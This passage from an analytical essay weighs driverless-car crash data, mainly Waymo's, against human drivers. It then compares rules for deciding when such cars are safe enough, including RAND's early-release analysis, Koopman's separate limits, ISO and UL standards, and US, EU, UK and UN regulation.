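The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the cars did slightly worse than people, based on two crashes. The San Francisco result may reflect gaps in police records. Waymo (2025) notes that California's records omit many crashes that caused only property damage, which makes human drivers look better. For injury crashes in San Francisco, the IIHS data show a 76% reduction.

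In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but warned that federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the insurers' trade association NAMIC also still needs credible figures on the frequency, severity, cause and repair cost of claims. Without those, insurers cannot price automated miles differently from human ones.

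### Tesla, Zoox, Cruise and Baidu

No other operator has published enough data for a similar test. Teoh and colleagues found 10 crashes serious enough to report to the police for Zoox and 50 for Cruise, but could not calculate crash rates without full mileage data. They judged that Cruise's car was, or might have been, the main contributor in 22% of its driverless crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo, but these percentages don't show which company crashed more often.

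Tesla's cars had driven about 380,000 miles without a human inside by late July 2026, according to ifeng. Human drivers would have had one or two police-reported crashes over that distance. Even with no crashes, Tesla could only have ruled out a rate above about eight per million miles (3/0.38), nearly double the human rate. Tesla has since announced 10 million autonomous miles. If those were all unsupervised and free of injuries, they would be enough to show that its cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers, but not fewer serious injuries. Showing that would take about 14 million miles without a serious crash, based on Waymo's benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles.

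Baidu's Apollo Go cars have driven about 240 million miles, nearly as many as Waymo's had by June, but no comparable crash rate appears to be public for Baidu or the other Chinese operators. The evidence that driverless cars are safer than human drivers therefore covers only Waymo.

### Replaying fatal crashes

Because data on deaths accumulate slowly, Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler are also useful. In simulation, Waymo's driving system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of crashes according to Waymo's safety page, or 75% according to a later paper by Scanlon and colleagues.

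The 100% is less surprising than it sounds, because many of these conflicts begin when somebody speeds, runs a light or drifts out of a lane, and a car that does none of those things doesn't start them. The simulations support the simplest form of the argument about common human errors. The second result is more impressive because the other driver still makes the mistake.

But the method samples only situations in which a human driver failed badly enough to kill someone, so it leaves out those that people handle easily and a machine might not. A car could avoid 90 of 100 such deaths and cause 20 new ones in other situations, and the reconstructions would still show a 90% success rate. The sample wasn't designed to include a person already lying under the car, the situation in which Cruise's software failed.

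### What an average can hide

Crash rates on the road do include those machine errors, so they are the best available check on the heavy tail. If, as in the earlier example, a driverless car meets one dangerous surprise per million miles, and nearly every surprise is of a new kind, Waymo's cars would have met about 270 of them. Any injuries those surprises caused are already counted in the 183 injury crashes, nearly half of which were rear-end collisions. Waymo similarly argues that its crash rates would not be so low if its cars couldn't handle difficult situations. At least within Waymo's present operating domain, and with remote assistance, rare situations are not causing enough harm to cancel the gains from careful driving.

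Software with a good average safety record could still have a dangerous flaw. Suppose Waymo's software had a fault like Cruise's, one that no careful driver has, and it seriously injured someone once every 50 million miles. It would have added about five serious crashes by June, and the reduction would have been about 85% instead of 95%, which is still an excellent record.

Crash statistics also leave out dangerous incidents that end without contact. In January 2026 a Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Austin, an incident listed in NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*. It doesn't count toward a crash rate, and neither do most of the cases where cars drove into closed freeway lanes. If a child had stepped out from behind the bus and been hit, it would have counted as one crash. A crash that killed five people would also count as one serious crash, the same as a crash that broke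 somebody's leg.

The range of 85% to 99% also assumes that crashes happen independently. Cars that share software can all go wrong in the same week, as Waymo's did after the update that worsened their behaviour around school buses. Past mileage is little help in predicting whether a future update will be bad.

A clean record also shows little about any one kind of failure. As with trolley-style dilemmas, a failure that has never happened in 271 million miles could still happen as often as once every 90 million miles. If driverless cars did all of America's driving, that rate would mean about 36,000 failures a year, nearly as many as the country's road deaths in 2024.

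## Rules for deciding when a driverless car is safe enough

Mileage cannot rule out every kind of failure before driverless cars are widely used, so whoever approves them needs a rule for when the evidence is good enough. People who prioritise preventing common human errors usually favour a single comparison of total harm between driverless cars and human drivers. Those who worry more about rare failures tend to want several separate limits, and would hold back a car that exceeds any of them.

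### Positive risk balance

The single comparison is known as positive risk balance. A driverless car must cause no more harm overall than the human driving it replaces, with a margin k if the regulator wants one:

H(car) ≤ (1 − k) × H(human)

One test is whether a driverless car is expected to cause less total harm than human drivers. A death in flood water counts the same as a death at a red light, so rare events matter only as far as they add to the total. Germany's ethics commission proposed this test in 2017 as one requirement among several. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, note that the industry usually singles it out.

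*The Enemy of Good*, which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves wrote for RAND in 2017, compares releasing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, also from 2017, Kalra and Groves list what their model does not predict and its users must therefore assume, including how much driving grows, how fast human-driven cars get safer, how quickly people adopt driverless cars, how safe those cars are at first and how fast they improve.

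The researchers tried 500 possible futures. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), early release saved more lives in the near term in most of them, and in the long term in all of them. Two of the futures look like this:

| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| First sold | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than people | nearly perfect |
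| About 90% safer than people | by 2035 | from 2040 |
| 80% of American miles | after 40 years | after 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The lives saved are a sum over the years:

lives saved = Σₜ Dₜ sₜ kₜ

Dₜ is the number of deaths there would be in year t without driverless cars, sₜ is the driverless share of traffic, and kₜ is how much safer the cars are by then. A simplified version, with 40,000 deaths every year and straight-line growth in share and safety, gives 840,000 lives saved for early release and about 430,000 for waiting. RAND's totals are higher because travel grows in its scenarios, but the ratio is nearly the same.

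In the simplified version, only 7% of the lives saved by early release are saved in the first 15 years, while the cars are still improving. Early release has the advantage almost entirely because it puts more driverless cars on the road after 2035, when they are as safe as the ones regulators would have waited for. The length of the wait therefore matters most. If engineers needed only five years to make the car 90% safer, waiting would save about 860,000 lives in the simplified version, slightly more than early release, because people adopt the safer car faster.

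*The Enemy of Good* calls such rapid improvement without widespread use implausible. Waymo's record casts some doubt on that. Its cars drive only about one of every 16,000 miles driven in the United States, yet they have 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, so on injuries they have passed RAND's 75% threshold. Waymo did this while carrying passengers in chosen cities with remote assistance, whereas RAND was considering cars that anyone could buy. Still, a company evidently doesn't need millions of cars on the road to make them well over 10% safer than human drivers.

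The 10% threshold is also the hardest to check. A fleet that is 90% safer than human drivers must drive about 400 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it causes fewer deaths than they do. If it is only 10% safer, it must drive more than 20 billion miles for a 50% chance of showing this, which would take Waymo about a century at its present pace. A regulator who accepts 10% therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, such as injury crashes and simulation.

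(RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and had worked on Google's driverless car project. It states that neither he nor those companies influenced the report.)

### If early failures slow adoption

Kalra thinks driverless cars should go on sale when their safety is "somewhere in between" just better than the average driver and nearly perfect. She warns that a crash by even a fairly safe car could provoke a backlash that halts the industry, potentially causing the greatest loss of life of all.

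RAND's totals give an idea of how likely the backlash would have to be. Let p be the chance that early release ends the technology for good, and assume that waiting removes this danger completely. Early release is still the better bet if

(1 − p) × 1.1 million > 580,000

which holds for any p below 47%. A temporary setback does less damage. In the simplified version, a backlash would have to clear the roads and delay a fresh start until about 2035 before waiting for 2040 came out ahead. The cars would still spread more slowly after the restart than ones that arrive nearly perfect.

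Cruise's collision in 2023 was a partial test. It ended one company's service, but Waymo kept driving in the same city.

### Koopman's separate limits

Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, accepts positive risk balance only as a starting point. He borrows an idea from the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Instead of pushing one number as far as it will go, a decision-maker sets a threshold for each requirement and accepts any design that clears them all. Koopman suggests eight requirements:

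- no more statistical harm than comparable human-driven vehicles cause
- defensive driving as good as a competent commercial driver's
- no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users
- no unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall
- obedience to road rules, except where a reasonable driver would depart from them
- no behaviour that could cost a human driver their licence
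- conformity with industry safety standards
- no added harm across the transport system, for instance from drawing people off buses and trains

To show why positive risk balance is not enough, Koopman imagines that driverless cars replace every human driver overnight and American road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, hit by cars that were speeding and had just run a red light. This fleet easily passes the test of positive risk balance. Koopman guesses that the children's deaths would get far more attention than the 30,000 lives saved, and thinks that would be right. He stresses that he doesn't expect anything like this to happen.

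The example changes several things at once. The victims are children, the cars break the law, and a single pattern accounts for every death. Suppose instead that each of the 10,000 deaths came from a different rare failure, such as hitting a fallen wardrobe or misjudging a flooded underpass, and that the victims were spread among drivers, passengers and pedestrians as they are today. The case against the fleet would be much weaker, even though every death would result from a rare failure.

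Another of Koopman's examples involves no freak failures. In it, robotaxi passengers face no risk, but pedestrian deaths triple from their 2022 level of 7,522 to about 22,600. Many people would object even though total deaths fall by more than 40%. His examples therefore support a limit on who bears the harm, and perhaps on reckless driving, but they don't show that rare failures matter in themselves.

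The school-crossing example does show indirectly, though, that a rare fault may not appear in a fleet's death record. If software with that fault drove every car in the country, it would kill 10,000 children a year, or 27 a day, which is one per 330 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have about a 44% chance of covering Waymo's 271 million miles without killing a child.

Someone who judges safety by total deaths could account for fairness by giving some deaths more weight. In the pedestrian example, the new world is worse if a pedestrian's death counts for more than about 2.2 times a passenger's. In the children example, the threshold is about four times, ignoring children who already die on the roads. Koopman rejects weights because they let a gain for one group offset a loss to another. He asks whether preventing one passenger's death would entitle a car to ignore a bunch of red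 lights.

### What extra limits cost

Adding requirements can lead to more deaths. Any design that meets all eight requirements also meets each one individually, so the safest design that has to meet all eight cannot be safer overall than the safest design that has to meet only one.

Delaying deployment can also lead to deaths. Suppose a fleet that is 80% safer than people is ready to take over 1% of American driving. It would save about 310 lives a year, so spending six more months to satisfy another limit would lead to about 160 more deaths. If those months uncover a fault that would have killed somebody every 200 million miles, repairing it saves about 165 lives a year, which makes up for the deaths from the delay within about a year. If the months are spent on documents for a standard that the car already meets in substance, the delay saves no lives to offset those deaths. Under the same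 assumptions, a fleet with Waymo's present mileage would save about two lives a year. Delays from extra limits would therefore lead to few deaths now but could lead to many more as fleets grow, though RAND would add that a delay now also postpones that growth.

Koopman concedes part of this in a footnote. He thinks the public will first accept cars that save "potentially not-quite-as-many lives" while meeting the other limits, and that companies can then increase the number saved. His thresholds are also mostly comparisons with human drivers, and once a car meets them, he sees no reason to hold it back for being imperfect. This is fairly close to Kalra's position between the extremes.

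His last requirement is the hardest to defend, because a carmaker has little control over how much people travel. A reader of the essay objected that people benefit from trips they would not otherwise have taken. The reader pointed out that society could reduce crashes by strictly enforcing a 40 mph limit on interstate highways, but chooses not to.

### Whether people judge by averages

Kalra's point about backlash and Koopman's about headlines both depend on how people react to a single crash, but their evidence is rather indirect. RAND's article refers to studies in which people had little tolerance for mistakes by machines. Koopman cites an AAA survey from early 2025 in which a majority were afraid of self-driving technology. Neither finding separates people who have considered the average safety record and judged it inadequate from people who remember one terrible crash.

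The evidence from people's behavior is mixed. Waymo's ridership grew during 2026 despite the Santa Monica collision and the recalls, so its failures have not caused large numbers of riders to leave. But the company was also opening in new cities, and its riders choose to use the cars, while pedestrians, such as a parent walking a child to school, have not agreed to the risk.

Regulators have reacted more to particular failures, as with California's freeway ban and the suspension of Cruise's permits. Neither is strong evidence of this, because Waymo's crash record is of little use for judging freeway safety, and Cruise had also failed to tell regulators clearly what happened.

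Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys on dilemmas suggest that people can care about both the total harm and who bears it. None of this shows that one bad crash outweighs a good record, and Koopman's claim about headlines remains a plausible guess.

### Known and unknown hazards

Engineering standards mostly define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262, the international standard on faults in vehicle electronics, defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts" (quoted in Koopman and Widen). This definition sets no numerical limit. The standard covers only malfunctions, such as a failed sensor.

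A companion standard from 2022, ISO 21448, covers failures that occur even though all of a car's parts work, such as not recognising a person in yellow clothing. It deals with incomplete requirements and the technical limits of sensors and software. The circumstance that exposes such a weakness, here the yellow clothing, is called a triggering condition.

Under ISO 21448, engineers sort scenarios by whether they know about them and whether they are hazardous. The problem with yellow clothing was an unknown hazardous scenario until Koopman's team found it. It then became a known hazardous scenario, which retraining could make harmless. A maker has to keep shrinking the unknown hazardous group until the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable. Koopman and Widen object that the standard presumes a company can do this before release, which may be impossible if hazards have a heavy tail. Turing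 and Good's method would at least give a rough estimate of how much is still unknown.

UL 4600, a standard written specifically for autonomous vehicles, starts from that uncertainty. The maker has to produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is acceptably safe in a given environment. For a child hidden behind parked cars, one strand might run as follows:

1. The claim is that the car won't seriously injure a child who steps out from behind a parked vehicle.
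2. The argument is that it slows down enough, wherever its view is blocked, to stop or nearly stop.
3. The evidence is the stopping-distance calculation, track tests with mannequins, and speeds from the fleet's logs.
4. An indicator counts how often someone appears closer than the car can stop. If the count is higher than the argument assumed, the engineers have to revise the case.

The last step matters most for rare scenarios. UL 4600 requires companies to monitor such indicators and use what they learn to revise the design, so a surprise after release counts against the original argument. The standard also strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards. Automotive practice under ISO 26262 is to judge each hazard's risk separately, so the car described earlier, with a thousand rare faults that are each negligible alone, could pass. UL 4600's weakness is that the company making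 the car writes the safety case and has considerable freedom to define "safe".

Companies can largely decide for themselves whether to follow either standard. Koopman calls the car industry unique in having no practical expectation that vehicles conform to its own safety standards, though he expects that to change.

### American recall law

American federal law requires very little regarding rare scenarios before a vehicle is released. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which are mostly specific tests of conventional features. After release, NHTSA can act against a defect that poses "an unreasonable risk to safety". Koopman and Widen explain that such a defect is usually a particular behaviour or fault that the agency can connect to a pattern of incidents, and that NHTSA has not historically considered a vehicle's overall balance of risk.

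A fleet with an excellent average safety record can still face a recall over how it behaves around school buses, even if nobody is hurt. Conversely, the roads could become much more dangerous without any specific defect to recall. Koopman imagines a city where every car drives as well as an average licensed 18-year-old, reacting quickly but missing subtle warnings and relying too much on its reflexes. A heavy tail of rare failures would also escape a recall, because even a thousand failures form no pattern if each is of a different kind.

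The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would widen NHTSA's powers over driverless cars and aims to replace the states' separate rules with a federal framework.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union wrote positive risk balance into law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk, for occupants and other road users, that is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. It also mentions edge cases by name. Alongside ordinary traffic and component failures, a maker must select and test "critical scenarios", which include unexpected conditions of exceptionally low probability. Authorities then check whether the maker's safety concept covers them. The regulation is in force, with amendments up to March 2026. It originally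 covered only driverless vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in car parks.

Whether the school-crossing fleet in Koopman's thought experiment passes could depend on how officials interpret "comparable situations". The fleet passes if they compare all driving at once, but fails if they compare only driving at school crossings.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with two aims, which the law firm Lewis Silkin sets out in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and road safety in Great Britain must be better with them than without them.

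The first aim is much stricter than RAND's 10%. By the rough American figures, a car that only matched sober drivers who don't speed would be almost 50% safer than average. The second aim covers the whole road system, so it could in principle rule out cars that drive well but add a lot of traffic.

For rare scenarios, it matters most how officials will judge whether a car drives carefully. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* describes principles based on how careful drivers behave, under five themes that include hazard anticipation and adaptability to road conditions. A maker would presumably have to show that the car slows for a ball before any child appears, not just that it brakes quickly afterwards. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* accompanies the draft, so public opinion has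 at least a formal place in the process.

None of this binds carmakers yet. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the principles to go before Parliament in 2027, and Beyond the Vote (2026), which follows parliamentary business, reports that the full framework should arrive by late 2027.

The different rules give different answers for the imaginary fleets:

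| Fleet | Positive risk balance | US recall law | Britain's draft approach | Koopman's limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 children die in the same way | Allowed | Recalled | Probably blocked | Blocked |
| 10,000 people die in unrelated freak failures | Allowed | Mostly untouched | Depends on what a careful driver would have done | Depends on the same thing |
| Every car drives like an 18-year-old | Blocked | Untouched | Blocked | Blocked |

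The entry in the third column is "Probably" because a fleet that kills 10,000 people a year is still safer overall than careful human drivers would be. Only a judgment about how the cars behave, such as whether they run red lights, would stop the fleet.

### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. Gardner (2026) explains in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use* that the car must match a competent and careful human driver and create no unreasonable risk. Its maker has to show that it responds properly in normal, critical and failure scenarios, using a safety case backed by simulation, track tests and real driving. The maker must also have an audited safety management system, monitor its cars in use and report safety incidents.

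According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the draft sets no numerical requirements. It imposes general duties, such as not causing collisions and trying to reduce the severity of those the car cannot avoid. Uber's software in Tempe would have had trouble meeting the second duty, because it did not brake at full strength merely to make a crash less severe. Leaving out numbers makes sense for rare scenarios, since nobody can write a test for an event nobody has thought of. But it means that a great deal depends on how sceptically an official reads the manufacturer's argument.

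The word "foreseeable" limits the duty. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, describes the aim as preventing "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" deaths and injuries. An unforeseeable event would fall outside that aim, which gives makers a reason to call a failure unforeseeable and critics a reason to answer as Koopman did about Santa Monica.

*ADS guidance and interpretation*, a page in GlobalAutoRegs' archive of regulatory papers, includes a proposal to stop listing "collision" in draft guidance as an example of a failure to meet the requirements. The reason given is that some collisions are unavoidable, for instance when a road user suddenly appears in the car's way. Some are, but to tell which ones, an approval authority would have to look at the car's speed before the road user appeared.

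The forum adopted two versions of the rules because countries approve cars in different ways. One is a global technical regulation, which each country has to bring into its own law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a government that decides it can't do this must give its reasons in writing. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules. China is preparing a more detailed national regulation based on the draft, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

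The second version, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. It can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, because a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. More than a fifth of them would have to object to stop it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted that the new rules would take effect in about a month, which was too early for Regulation 185.
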